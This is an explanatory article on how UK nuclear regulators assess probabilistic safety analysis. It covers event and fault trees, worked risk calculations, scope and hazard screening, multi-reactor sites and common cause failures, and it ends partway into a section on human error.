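# How UK nuclear regulators judge the adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis

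## What probabilistic safety analysis is and where it stands in UK regulation

Probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) is a method for estimating how often a nuclear facility could suffer accidents of each severity, and from what causes. Analysts build a logical model of the plant, enter the frequencies of events that could start an accident and the probabilities that safety equipment or operators will then fail, and calculate the expected number of accidents per year. For a power reactor, that number is a very small fraction of one. Engineers in the United States call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

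The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects a PSA from anyone who wants to build or run a power reactor. Its inspectors ask what the model covers, how closely it matches the plant, how uncertain it is and who has checked it. ONR does not accept or reject a plant on the result. *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), ONR's guide for its own staff, describes PSA as only one view of risk, which inspectors should combine with other kinds of analysis and good engineering principles.

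### The site licence and the safety case

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence from ONR. The licence goes to a company, has no end date and can cover a site from construction to final clean-up. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) explains in *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), its report on UK compliance with the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, that most of these set goals rather than detailed rules. Each licensee works out its own arrangements for meeting the conditions.

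A licence does not by itself give a company permission to build. Sizewell C Ltd's licence for two reactors in Suffolk took effect on 7 May 2024. ONR kept the power to require the company to seek further permission before starting safety-related construction and at later stages up to commercial operation.

Condition 23 obliges the licensee to produce an adequate safety case. ONR's 2026 guide *Safety cases* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. A safety case might include the claim that the fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults, supported by engineering calculations, test results or operating records. The licensee is responsible for the case, and ONR judges it. ONR calls whoever has this responsibility the dutyholder. Its PSA guides also apply the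 term to reactor vendors, whose designs ONR can examine through generic design assessment (GDA) before anyone has applied to build them at a particular site.

The safety case for a complex, high-hazard plant must contain a PSA, which accompanies two other analyses. Design basis analysis uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to test whether the safety measures cope with a defined set of faults. Severe accident analysis covers accidents in which those measures have failed.

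Inspectors use some terms from law and policy when they discuss the results. British law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a duty ONR usually calls ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A basic safety level (BSL) is a level of risk that ONR expects any new facility to at least meet. A basic safety objective (BSO) is a lower level, below which inspectors need not seek further improvements, although the dutyholder must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

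### Principles and guides for inspectors

Inspectors judge safety cases against the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), which date from 1979 and have had several editions. The current edition, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Chief Nuclear Inspector had found no significant gaps in the previous edition but recommended reviewing it to incorporate lessons from the accident.

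Most of the principles are guidance to inspectors and are worded with "should", but a principle can be binding where it refers to a legal requirement. ONR tells inspectors to put an overall balance of safety ahead of satisfying every principle, and it warns designers that the SAPs are not sufficient on their own as a design standard. A dutyholder may take a different approach, but ONR then needs assurance that the outcome is equivalent and may examine the case more closely to get it.

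The technical assessment guides (TAGs) sit below the SAPs and help inspectors apply the principles to particular subjects. Two of them cover PSA, both from September 2024. ONR's *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024) is for specialists and has a long appendix of detailed expectations for nuclear power plants. The guide on the use of PSA is for inspectors in other fields, such as electrical engineering or human factors, who encounter PSA results. ONR states in the specialist guide that dutyholders should not treat it as a prescriptive set of legal requirements and may use other methods if these lead to equally valid outcomes. An inspector who finds that a PSA departs from the guide therefore still has to decide whether the departure matters.

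ONR has been cutting back this guidance. In June 2026, after a government-commissioned taskforce had called for simpler safety cases, it merged two older TAGs into the present guide on safety cases (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). The specialist PSA guide predates the merger and still refers inspectors to one of the guides ONR replaced.

### How analysts build the model

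A PSA begins with initiating events, the faults and hazards that could start an accident. Examples include a burst pipe, a fire, an operator's mistake and the loss of power from the national grid. Analysts estimate the annual frequency of each event from the plant's own records where they can, and otherwise from data on similar plants or the wider industry.

For each initiating event, or group of similar ones, they then draw an event tree, which starts from that event and forks at each safety function the plant needs in response. By convention, the upper branch means success and the lower branch means failure. Each route through the tree is a possible accident sequence, and supporting calculations of temperatures, pressures and flows show whether the fuel survives it.

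The probability at each fork comes from a fault tree. Analysts build the tree by working backwards from a failure, such as "no emergency power". They ask what could cause it, then what could cause that, until they reach individual events for which they have data, such as a pump not starting, a valve being out for repair or an operator missing a step. Logic gates connect the events. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the failure above, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen.

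The trees become much more useful when analysts link them. Suppose two cooling systems draw on the same electrical switchboard. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would treat the shared switchboard as two independent ones. A linked model treats the switchboard's failure as a single event that disables both systems. ONR describes PSA as often the only technique that can identify such complex dependencies in a power reactor. Simpler studies, usually called quantitative risk assessments, may use either type of tree but typically do not link them.

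Software then works through the linked model and lists the minimal cutsets, which are sets of failures that together cause the unwanted outcome but would not cause it if any one of them were missing. The frequency of a cutset is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the other failures in it. When these probabilities are small, adding up the cutset frequencies gives a close approximation to the total frequency of the outcome.

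All the inputs should be best estimates, meaning values as realistic as the analysts can make them, without deliberate pessimism or optimism. Engineers usually add safety margins, but in a PSA a pessimistic figure for one contributor to risk can hide another that matters more. ONR allows some pessimism where the uncertainty is high and a figure meant to be realistic might prove unjustifiably optimistic.

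### A worked example

In this invented example, a reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel after shutdown. It loses off-site power once in twenty years on average, a frequency of 0.05 per year. Two diesel generators should then start, and either is enough. Each fails with probability 0.02. If both fail, the operators turn to a diverse backup, a system of a different type that shares nothing with the diesels, which fails with probability 0.1. If the backup also fails, the fuel overheats and is damaged.

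A first estimate would multiply all the figures together. This gives a chance of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, that both diesels fail. The damage frequency is then 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is equivalent to one accident in 500,000 years of operation.

The calculation assumes that the diesels fail independently. Real ones often come from the same manufacturer, burn fuel from the same delivery and go through maintenance with the same crew, so a bad batch of fuel or a repeated mistake could stop both. This is a common cause failure. Suppose that 5% of each diesel's failures are of this sort. The probability of 0.02 then splits into 0.001 for a shared failure that takes out both machines and 0.019 for an independent failure of each. Both diesels are lost with probability 0.001 + 0.019², or 0.001361, and the damage frequency becomes:

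0.05 × (0.001 + 0.019²) × 0.1 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year

That is about one accident in 150,000 years, more than three times the frequency in the first answer. The event tree has three end points.

| After loss of off-site power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.05 × 0.998639 | 0.0499 |
| Both diesels fail, backup works | 0.05 × 0.001361 × 0.9 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
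| Both diesels and backup fail: fuel damage | 0.05 × 0.001361 × 0.1 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Two minimal cutsets lead to fuel damage. The first combines loss of off-site power, the shared diesel failure and failure of the backup, and contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The second replaces the shared diesel failure with two independent ones and contributes about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Shared causes account for only 5% of each diesel's failures but nearly three quarters of the damage frequency. In a real analysis, the equivalent of that 5% would also be among the harder numbers to support, because machines seldom fail together and there are few records.

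ONR does calculations like this for real plants. It holds copies of the PSA models for every civil reactor operating or under construction in the UK, and can rerun them after an incident. In one anonymised case from ONR's guide on the use of PSA, a facility lost its grid supplies several times, causing unplanned shutdowns and some damage to plant. The model assumed the normal frequency of loss of off-site power for that type of facility. ONR's analysts raised it to match what had happened, and the increase in risk fell into the highest of their four categories of significance. Inspectors used the result in discussions with the dutyholder. In the invented reactor, losing the grid ten times as often would raise the damage frequency tenfold, to 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, with no change to any equipment on the site.

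### From damaged fuel to harm

Fuel damage is not yet harm to anyone, and analysts divide the model into levels according to how far it follows an accident.

Level 1 runs from the initiating event to fuel damage. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. This is the sum of the contributions from all initiating events. A real plant has many, and the 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ above would be the contribution from only one.

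Level 2 starts with the damaged fuel and follows what happens inside the containment, the structure that should keep radioactive material from escaping. Analysts sort the outcomes into release categories, each with a source term that describes how much of each radioactive substance gets out, when and from where. They use these categories to estimate the large release frequency, the number of large radioactive releases per reactor per year. If the containment of the invented reactor failed in one in ten of its fuel damage accidents, this sequence would add 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ to that frequency.

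Level 3 takes the release out into the environment and estimates its effects on people and their surroundings.

ONR sets its accident risk criteria in terms of radiation doses and deaths, so even a very low core damage frequency does not by itself show that a plant meets them. The PSA levels were developed around water-cooled reactors with a separate containment building. Some other designs have no clear line between Level 1 and Level 2, and for facilities without a dedicated containment, ONR accepts that analysts may go more directly from the fault to the dose.

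### How PSA developed in Britain

The first British nuclear power stations with PSA models were the advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), a British design with a graphite core and carbon dioxide coolant. For the first five stations (Dungeness B, Hinkley Point B, Hunterston B, Hartlepool and Heysham 1), the models came after the reactors started operating. The designers had relied on a deterministic safety case, which shows that the plant can cope with specified faults but does not estimate how often accidents would happen. Parts of the later PSAs are still closely tied to that case, especially the parts that cover hazards.

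The designers of the last two AGR stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, had a PSA of the reactor at power during design. They used it to improve the separation between safety systems, so that one hazard was less likely to disable several of them. Both stations also have a risk monitor, a version of the PSA model that staff use to follow the risk as equipment goes in and out of service.

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor and the last station to enter service in Britain, has a much broader analysis that includes shutdown states and hazards and, according to DESNZ, covers all three levels. The station uses it to plan maintenance and outages, assess modifications and support changes to its operating limits. The AGR analyses are still what DESNZ calls hybrids, which combine a Level 1 model with estimates of the dose to a person off the site. None of them covers shutdown states. After Fukushima,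 analysts produced a Level 2 study for one AGR to represent the fleet. It gave the operator, EDF Energy, further evidence that AGR staff would have hours to respond to an accident where staff at a pressurised water reactor might have minutes.

Designs that have recently completed GDA had broad PSAs covering internal faults, hazards and fuel storage and handling in all operating states. A PSA can still change substantially after GDA. For Hinkley Point C, now under construction in Somerset, the PSA's developers replaced the GDA model with a new one built using KB3, a semi-automated tool that let them create detailed fault trees from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams. By 2024 they had added detailed models of fire, flooding and earthquakes, an updated Level 2 analysis and a Level 3 analysis.

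### The five principles

Five of the SAPs deal directly with PSA. In the 2014 edition they are numbered FA.10 to FA.14, where FA stands for fault analysis. That edition, with minor revisions from January 2020, remains in force until ONR issues its successor. ONR published a draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*, in July 2026. It took comments until 18 September and planned to publish the final version in December, according to ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026). The draft renumbers the five principles but does not change their wording.

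| 2014 edition | 2026 draft | Subject | What ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA.10 | PSA.1 | Need | The dutyholder carries out a suitable and sufficient PSA as part of fault analysis and design |
| FA.11 | PSA.2 | Validity | The PSA matches the current design and operation of the facility or site |
| FA.12 | PSA.3 | Scope and extent | The PSA covers every significant source of radioactivity, every permitted operating state and every relevant initiating fault |
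| FA.13 | PSA.4 | Adequate representation | The model is an adequate representation of the facility or site |
| FA.14 | PSA.5 | Use | The dutyholder uses the PSA to inform the design and help keep the site safe in operation |

Under FA.10, ONR expects a PSA for power reactors, for other facilities of significant complexity, and wherever the risk might come close to its numerical levels. A store with a small amount of radioactive material and no moving parts would not normally need one. At some old waste stores, nobody knows exactly what is inside, so a PSA might not produce meaningful results. For these, ONR suggests a simpler bounding analysis, which can at least show which uncertainties are worth reducing.

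None of the five principles contains a number. ONR explains "suitable and sufficient" as broad enough to capture the risk from the facility and detailed enough to help demonstrate that the risk is ALARP. A PSA could therefore show a risk well below the BSO and still be inadequate, for instance because it left out the weeks when the reactor is shut down for refuelling. The AGR analyses have that gap on a literal reading of FA.12. But ONR's specialist guide states that ONR considers a proportionate approach reasonable for plants built to earlier standards and expects the fullest scope only for new ones.

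## What the analysis must cover

A PSA with the full scope described in FA.12 takes a great deal of work, and ONR does not expect one from every facility. Inspectors first decide whether a facility needs a PSA, and then how much of the full scope they can reasonably ask for.

### Which facilities need one

Power reactors always need a PSA under FA.10. Other facilities need one if they are complex or if their risk might come close to ONR's numerical levels, and inspectors have to judge whether either applies.

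ONR inspectors judge complexity by considering whether ordinary design basis analysis could capture how initiating events, equipment, operators and support systems depend on one another. If they doubt it, they ask to see a PSA or a simpler quantitative risk assessment. For example, a chemical plant for nuclear fuel in which several processes share ventilation and power supplies might need a PSA even though it has no reactor.

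The numerical test requires an estimate of how close the risk is to a limit, but a rough, pessimistic estimate is often enough. If a facility holds little radioactive material and its risk is low even on unfavourable assumptions, a detailed model would add little. ONR considers that a PSA may be disproportionate where the dutyholder expects the frequency of off-site doses to fall below the BSO.

Operators of simpler facilities can still use parts of the method. ONR suggests that even a basic risk assessment, with some tests of how the result changes with the inputs, can show which features of a plant matter most. A fault tree without numbers can reveal a weakness. A dutyholder might also make a realistic estimate of one safety system's reliability, for example to argue that the risk is ALARP when the system does not fully meet a deterministic requirement. Operators who use these methods still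 need adequate design basis analysis.

### Sources, operating states and initiating events

A reactor site holds radioactive material in many places besides the core, including the ponds where spent fuel cools, the machines that move fuel and the tanks that store waste. The core usually presents the highest risk, but ONR warns that the risk from other sources may not be negligible. Inspectors check whether the dutyholder has identified the quantity, form and location of all radioactive material in the facility and justified any omissions from the model. Core damage does not apply to fuel in a pond, so analysts use fuel damage as the end point there.

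Analysts usually model the reactor at full power first and then extend the model to low power, start-up, shutdown, refuelling and maintenance. These periods matter even though a reactor that has shut down produces much less heat, because maintenance crews take safety equipment out of service during an outage and their work creates hazards of its own. ONR expects the analysis to consider welding and other hot work, extra combustible material, fire doors and seals that may not be in their normal state, temporary hoses that could cause a flood, and heavy loads that could fall on spent fuel. Operators may also have fewer working instruments and be less familiar with accidents that start from shutdown.

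Analysts divide an outage into plant operational states, each with its own level of residual heat, cooling arrangement and set of available equipment. They express the frequency of each initiating event per calendar year so that they can compare the states. For example, if an event would happen once in ten years in a plant that was always in one state, and the plant spends two weeks a year in that state, the event's frequency is 0.1 × 2/52, or about 0.004 a year.

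The list of initiating events should include partial failures as well as total ones. Analysts compile it by working systematically through the plant's systems and searching the records of similar plants. They also have to consider hazards, which *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles* (Thompson, Allmark and colleagues, 2015) divides by where they begin. Internal hazards start within the site boundary, where the dutyholder has some control over them, and include fires, internal floods, dropped loads and explosions. External hazards include earthquakes, extreme weather, coastal flooding and aircraft crashes.

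Hazards can also happen together. A storm can bring high winds and a high sea, an earthquake can start a fire, and a flood can last for days, during which an unrelated fault occurs. Inspectors expect the analysis to treat such combinations in proportion to their importance.

ONR notes that PSA does not usually cover initiating events caused by sabotage or terrorism, although researchers are looking at whether it could support security assessments. A PSA result therefore estimates only accidental risk.

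How far the model must follow an accident depends on the facility and the possible consequences. ONR expects at least a Level 2 analysis where an accident could have significant consequences off the site, and a Level 3 analysis for complex new facilities such as power stations. It also expects the analysis to include smaller accidents. In a pressurised water reactor, for example, a burst steam generator tube can let radioactive coolant escape without any damage to the core. An analysis that counted only core damage would leave out the resulting doses, which are low but within the range covered by ONR's numerical levels.

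### Screening hazards

Analysts cannot model every conceivable hazard in detail, so they start with a complete list and screen out those that do not matter for the plant. For example, Thompson and colleagues, who were ONR inspectors, explain that the direct effects of a volcanic eruption are not credible in the UK, although ash from a distant eruption may be.

To screen for fire risk, analysts divide the plant into compartments and discard those where a fire could neither start an accident nor damage important equipment. They estimate how often fires would occur in the rest, use those estimates to discard more, and study what remains in detail. ONR expects them to add up the estimated risk from everything they discarded and report it with the results, because risks that are negligible individually can matter in total.

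The screening can go wrong if analysts reuse their model of equipment faults without adapting it. ONR gives the example of a normally closed valve that has to stay closed. Losing electrical power does no harm because the valve stays closed, so the original fault trees may leave out its power supply. But a fire could damage the cables in a way that energises the valve and opens it.

Under the 2014 SAPs, a dutyholder can also screen out a discrete hazard if it occurs less than once in ten million years (10⁻⁷ a year) or has low consequences, as Thompson and colleagues explain. A discrete hazard is one that analysts can describe with a single frequency, such as an explosion at a neighbouring factory. Earthquakes and storms have no single frequency, because a rarer and more severe one is always possible. Analysts therefore describe them with a hazard curve, which shows how often each level of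 severity is likely to be exceeded.

ONR tells inspectors that a PSA may need to include initiating events as rare as 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in a billion years, if the potential radiological consequences are high. A rare event can cause as many accidents as a frequent one if it also destroys the barriers that would prevent them. For example, if a fault occurs once in ten years and all the barriers against it fail once in every hundred million occurrences, it causes accidents at a frequency of 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ a year. An event that occurs at 10⁻⁹ a year and always destroys every barrier causes accidents at the same frequency, although the fault occurs a hundred million times as often.

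Inspectors also check that analysts have not borrowed the cut-off from design basis analysis, which generally leaves out plant faults rarer than about 10⁻⁵ a year and uses a design earthquake with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. Thompson and colleagues cite a simplified calculation by three specialists in which most of the seismic risk came from earthquakes with frequencies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ a year. These are stronger than the design earthquake, so a PSA that stopped at the design basis would miss them. The calculation did not represent an actual plant, so the proportion could be different at a real site.

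The two thresholds of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ are hard to reconcile for a discrete hazard whose frequency falls between them and which would lead straight to a large release. Under the more practical 2026 draft of the SAPs, ONR would expect low-frequency faults in the PSA only if the results might affect the plant's design or operation, and would expect the dutyholder to justify any screening criteria. No operating record can establish a frequency of once in a billion years, so for events this rare inspectors are judging the dutyholder's argument. ONR asks dutyholders to keep a list of the events they excluded as too improbable, with the reasons.

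### How a gap distorts priorities

Leaving something out of the PSA makes the total risk look too low. It also changes the apparent importance of everything that remains, which may be worse if the dutyholder uses the PSA to decide what to improve.

Suppose a model covers a reactor only at power and gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. One fault contributes 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of this, so it seems the obvious place to spend money. The analysts then add the shutdown states, which contribute another 3 × 10⁻⁶.

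| Contributor | Frequency per year | Share of the original model | Share with shutdown included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading fault at power | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60% | 24% |
| All other faults at power | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 40% | 16% |
| Shutdown states | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Not modelled | 60% |

Halving the risk from the leading fault would cut the total risk by 30% according to the original model, but by only 12% according to the complete one. Cutting the shutdown risk by a third would reduce the total by more. If the reactor is shut down for four weeks a year, the average risk per week is 18 times as high during shutdown as at power, which the original model does not show.

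ONR warns of this effect, in which an incomplete PSA draws attention to whatever the analysts happened to model. It asks inspectors to consider whether the dutyholder has estimated, where possible, the size of the contributions it left out. In the example above, even a rough estimate of between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 10 × 10⁻⁶ would have shown that shutdown deserved attention.

The same problem can arise with a single modification if it changes a system that the PSA barely represents, because the model may show almost no effect on risk. ONR expects the dutyholder to extend the model to cover the affected parts of the plant. If there is no time to do so, ONR accepts a qualitative assessment or a simpler calculation of the missing part. Incompleteness also makes the total risk estimate uncertain, and this uncertainty is harder to quantify than that from an uncertain failure rate.

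### Several reactors on one site

Analysts have traditionally built a PSA for one reactor at a time, but most nuclear sites have more than one facility. A storm or earthquake can affect them all. The facilities may share cooling water, power supplies or staff, and a radioactive release from one could prevent operators from working at another. Several reactors released radioactive material in the 2011 Fukushima accident.

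Multiplying the risk from one reactor by the number of reactors does not account for events that damage several reactors at once. Suppose each of two reactors has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. If their accidents were independent, the chance of both having one in the same year would be about 10⁻¹⁰. But if a tenth of each reactor's frequency comes from earthquakes strong enough to damage both, the frequency of the double accident is 10⁻⁶ a year, ten thousand times higher.

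PSAs for all the British sites with several reactors have so far concentrated on one representative unit. ONR explains that the AGR models take some account of the neighbouring reactor by identifying faults that affect more than one unit, such as loss of the grid, and by representing shared support systems, including feedwater supplies and the ability to connect one unit's equipment to the other. The Hinkley Point C PSA also covers a single unit, with an additional scoping analysis of the risk from the whole site.

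ONR advises starting from the expectation of a full-scope PSA, including effects across the site, but being pragmatic about whether a detailed multi-unit model is worth building. It sees little value in one for a site with only a few years left to operate. Some of the most uncertain numbers in a single-unit PSA, such as the probability of common cause failures or the strength of equipment in an earthquake, become even more uncertain when analysts apply them across two reactors. A model dominated by such assumptions might be of little use. ONR may want more detailed analysis for a new site, or for one where the facilities interact in complicated ways.

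Some of ONR's numerical levels apply to the whole site and others to each facility, so where the dutyholder draws the boundaries also matters. Inspectors watch for dutyholders who divide a site into many small facilities so that each one compares well with the levels.

Analysts have to estimate how much harm a double accident would do, as well as how often one would happen. A common shortcut is to calculate the effects of each release separately and add them. Jacobsen Analytics' *Research Report on Multi-Unit Level 3 PSA* (2019), commissioned by ONR, compares this shortcut with calculations that model both releases together. Jacobsen Analytics used PACE, a program developed by Public Health England, with many samples of weather at two sites, one in the south-west of England and one on the east coast. They modelled six pairs of simultaneous releases. For one type of release at the east coast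 site, they also delayed the second release by 6, 12 or 24 hours.

To estimate total deaths from two releases, the consultants added the deaths at each percentile of the two distributions and read the probability of 100 deaths from the combined curve. This worked well when the releases were simultaneous, and the estimated probability was still close with a six-hour delay. With delays of 12 and 24 hours, it was too low by 8% and 19%, because the weather had more time to change and spread the two plumes over a wider area.

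Early deaths from very high doses were a bigger problem. These occur only above a threshold dose, so two releases together can kill someone who would have survived either one alone. Where each release was large enough to cause some early deaths by itself, adding the results for each release underestimated the average number of early deaths by 17%. The underestimate rose to 57% when the model included countermeasures, which have their own thresholds and reach only a limited distance from the plant. Jacobsen Analytics recommended further analysis of such cases, which could help planners decide how large emergency planning zones should be and how far evacuation should extend.

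For most purposes these errors are small compared with the other uncertainties in a PSA. In the invented example of the two reactors, the frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten thousand, a subject the consultants deliberately left out. A site-level analysis therefore depends much more on whether analysts have found the shared causes than on how they add up the deaths.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further than any British operator. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a full-scope Level 3 study of a site with two pressurised water reactors. The project's analysts searched the whole site for dependencies and used them to estimate how often both reactors would suffer core damage. They combined the reactors with the spent fuel pools only in a proof of concept based on a large earthquake, because time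 and money were limited.

### New projects and old plants

ONR expects a PSA to cover more at licensing than during GDA, and more again before operation. During GDA, a design may have no site, so its analysts cannot know the local earthquake or flood hazard, and nobody has written the operating procedures yet. ONR still expects the PSA at this stage to be broad and detailed enough to influence the design.

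ONR's assessment of the UK ABWR, an advanced boiling water reactor, illustrates the difference. ONR judged the scope and content of the PSA adequate for GDA, but concluded that later versions would have to include the final design, the site's characteristics and practical matters such as maintenance schedules and the plan for refuelling outages. A favourable judgement at GDA therefore depends partly on what the dutyholder is expected to do later.

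Operators of older plants can leave more out of the PSA if they show that the effort of including it would be disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors weigh the hazard, the complexity of the plant and its remaining life. Many existing facilities, for instance, have no full Level 3 analysis, and ONR accepts an equivalent calculation of the harm to people off the site. At each periodic safety review, normally every ten years, the licensee has to consider extending its PSA, or producing one if it has none.

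This is a reasonable way to treat a reactor near the end of its life, but it does not remove the distortion described above. Because the AGR models omit shutdown, their results can be used to rank only the risks the models include. The 2026 draft of the SAPs addresses this with guidance that anyone using a PSA of limited scope should take account of what it omits.

### Novel designs

Vendors are now proposing small modular reactors and designs cooled by liquid metal or high-temperature gas. Most of ONR's expectations still apply to them, and the dutyholder has to identify and justify any exceptions. In 2022 ONR hosted an international symposium on PSA for such reactors, where 43 experts found several reasons why a complete analysis would be difficult.

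Finding the initiating events is likely to take more work. The usual risk measures may not fit, and ONR reports that some designs may need a Level 3 analysis to produce a useful measure. The computer codes that predict how an accident develops may not have been validated much for the new conditions. Methods for estimating human error may not suit a remote control room or an accident in which operators have a very long time to act.

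Passive safety systems rely on natural forces such as gravity or the circulation of warm water, and do not need pumps. In older reactors, systems driven by natural convection were mostly backups to powered equipment, and analysts assumed they would work and left them out of the PSA. This usually made the results only slightly optimistic, since many other systems had to fail before the backups were needed. In some new designs, natural convection is a principal means of cooling the reactor after shutdown. The forces driving it are weak, so a blockage, a leak or a pocket of gas could stop it. ONR now expects analysts to model these systems in the same way as powered ones, although it recognises that their failure probabilities are harder to estimate and that it may not be possible to test some of them fully before the reactor operates.

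Some proposals also change what counts as the facility. A vendor might commission a reactor in a factory, transport it to the site and later take it back for refuelling. It might run the reactor with little or no human intervention, or use it to heat a neighbouring industrial plant, which could have its own hazards. ONR notes that international guidance on these arrangements is still being developed, so the dutyholder has to propose where the analysis should begin and end.

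## How closely the model must match the plant

A PSA can cover every operating state and hazard and still misrepresent the plant. The analysts might assume one pump is enough when the reactor needs two, or overlook the fan that keeps the pump's motor from overheating. Under FA.13, ONR expects the model to give a credible picture of what contributes to the risk. Inspectors check a sample of the logic, the supporting calculations and the data, and concentrate on the parts that most affect the results.

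### Why the inputs should be realistic

ONR wants best estimates because a pessimistic input can hide the contributors that matter most. In the invented reactor with two diesel generators, for example, 5% of each diesel's failures stopped both machines. Analysts with little data might assume 20% to be cautious. The probability of losing both diesels would then rise from 0.001361 to 0.004 + 0.016², or 0.004256, and the frequency of fuel damage would triple to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

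The pessimistic figure would also make it look almost pointless to improve maintenance, for example with a new programme that halved each diesel's independent failures and left the shared ones unchanged.

| Assumed share of common cause failures | Both diesels fail now | Both fail with better maintenance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (realistic) | 0.001361 | 0.001 + 0.0095² = 0.001090 | 20% |
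| 20% (pessimistic) | 0.004256 | 0.004 + 0.008² = 0.004064 | 5% |

A dutyholder using the pessimistic model might turn down a programme that would really cut the risk by a fifth.

ONR accepts conservative calculations in a PSA if they show that a risk is low even on unfavourable assumptions, or if analysts use them to decide which faults need a realistic study. If no credible best estimate is available, analysts should make a reasonable assumption and test how much the result depends on it.

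Simplification can also make the model pessimistic. Analysts group similar initiating events to keep the number of event trees manageable, add up their frequencies, and treat every event in the group as if it were the most severe one. If a group contains nine mild faults and one severe one, the model has ten severe faults. ONR allows this but warns against gross conservatism. It also warns against very broad groups, such as "faults that shut down the reactor", because they can hide the particular fault to which the plant is vulnerable.

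### Success criteria and mission times

For each fork in an event tree, analysts define success criteria, which state the minimum equipment that has to work, how long it has to run, and the latest time at which operators can step in. Analysts derive these criteria from calculations of how the reactor would behave, using limits such as the temperature at which the metal cladding around the fuel fails. ONR expects the calculations to be realistic and specific to the plant. An analyst who borrows criteria from another reactor has to show that they apply.

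A small change in a criterion can have a large effect on the calculated probability of failure. Suppose a cooling system has three pumps, each of which fails with probability 0.01. A cautious calculation suggests that the reactor needs two of them, but a realistic one shows that it needs only one. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that the system fails is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ if it needs two pumps and 10⁻⁶ if it needs one. If 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops all three, the probabilities rise to 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. The realistic criterion then makes much less difference, because a shared failure disables the system whether it needs one pump or two.

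Inspectors can repeat some of the supporting calculations and compare the results. They also check whether the time allowed for an operator's action accounts for time spent on earlier actions. For example, operators who have 30 minutes to start a pump but spend the first 20 on another task have only 10 minutes left.

The mission time is how long equipment must keep running in the model after it starts. ONR expects it to last until the plant reaches a safe, stable state that it can maintain without starting any further systems. Analysts have often used 24 or 48 hours. Some new designs delay core damage for longer than that, and a model that stopped at 24 hours could count an accident still in progress as a success. If a sequence has not reached a stable state by the end of the mission time, ONR expects the analysts to count it as core damage.

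The choice of mission time affects the calculated probability of failure. A pump with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour while running has a probability of about 0.0024 of failing over 24 hours and 0.0072 over 72 hours.

### Dependencies and common causes

Linked fault trees can represent shared equipment only if the analysts know about it. Inspectors look for dependencies on power, cooling water, control signals and ventilation, and for physical ones such as steam from a burst pipe reaching nearby equipment. ONR's example is vapour that forms in a hot pipe and blocks the flow, which a wiring diagram would not show.

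Simplifying the model can hide these links. Analysts sometimes represent a group of parts as one "super-component" with a single failure probability. If two super-components each contain a relay fed by the same battery, the model treats them as independent unless the analysts model the battery separately. ONR expects analysts to list what each super-component contains. Inspectors also read a sample of the minimal cutsets, where a missing dependency may show up as an implausible combination of separate failures.

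Analysts estimate common cause failures together using a statistical model, because the safety analysis cannot represent every bad batch of fuel or repeated maintenance mistake as a separate event. The simplest such model, the beta factor model, assumes that a fixed share, beta, of each component's failures disables every component of the same type. The invented reactor used this model with a beta of 5%.

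The beta factor works well for two components but can be too pessimistic for four, because a shared cause might disable only two or three of them. The multiple Greek letter model adds factors for these cases. Suppose each of four diesels fails with probability 0.02, and 5% of those failures involve at least one other diesel. Half of the shared failures involve at least two others, and half of those involve all four diesels. The probability of losing all four to one cause is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.00025. The beta factor model would give 0.001.

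Because such failures are rare, analysts usually take these shares from American or international databases. They may then adjust the shares for the plant's defences, such as keeping the machines in separate rooms or having different crews maintain them. ONR expects the reasoning to be traceable and the analysis to include failures that cross system boundaries, which could occur if two different types of cooling system used the same model of circuit breaker.

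### Artificial asymmetries

Analysts can save work by assuming that a fault always happens in the same place. A reactor might have two identical cooling loops, A and B, each with an emergency pump, and a pipe could burst in either. If the model puts every burst in loop A, where it disables that loop's pump, the total frequency is still correct, but pump B appears to be the only one that matters after a burst.

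The error would mislead staff who used the model to decide which pump they could safely take out of service, or to rank equipment by its importance to risk. ONR therefore expects analysts to use enough event trees to avoid introducing asymmetries that the plant does not have. In this case, they could assign half the frequency to each loop.

### Human error

ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) divides the human actions that a safety case should consider into three types:

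| Type | When the error happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before the initiating event | A technician leaves a valve closed after a test, and nobody notices until the system has to work |
| B | As the cause of the initiating event | A maintenance worker isolates the wrong circuit and cuts off cooling |
| C | After the initiating event | Operators do not start a backup system in time |

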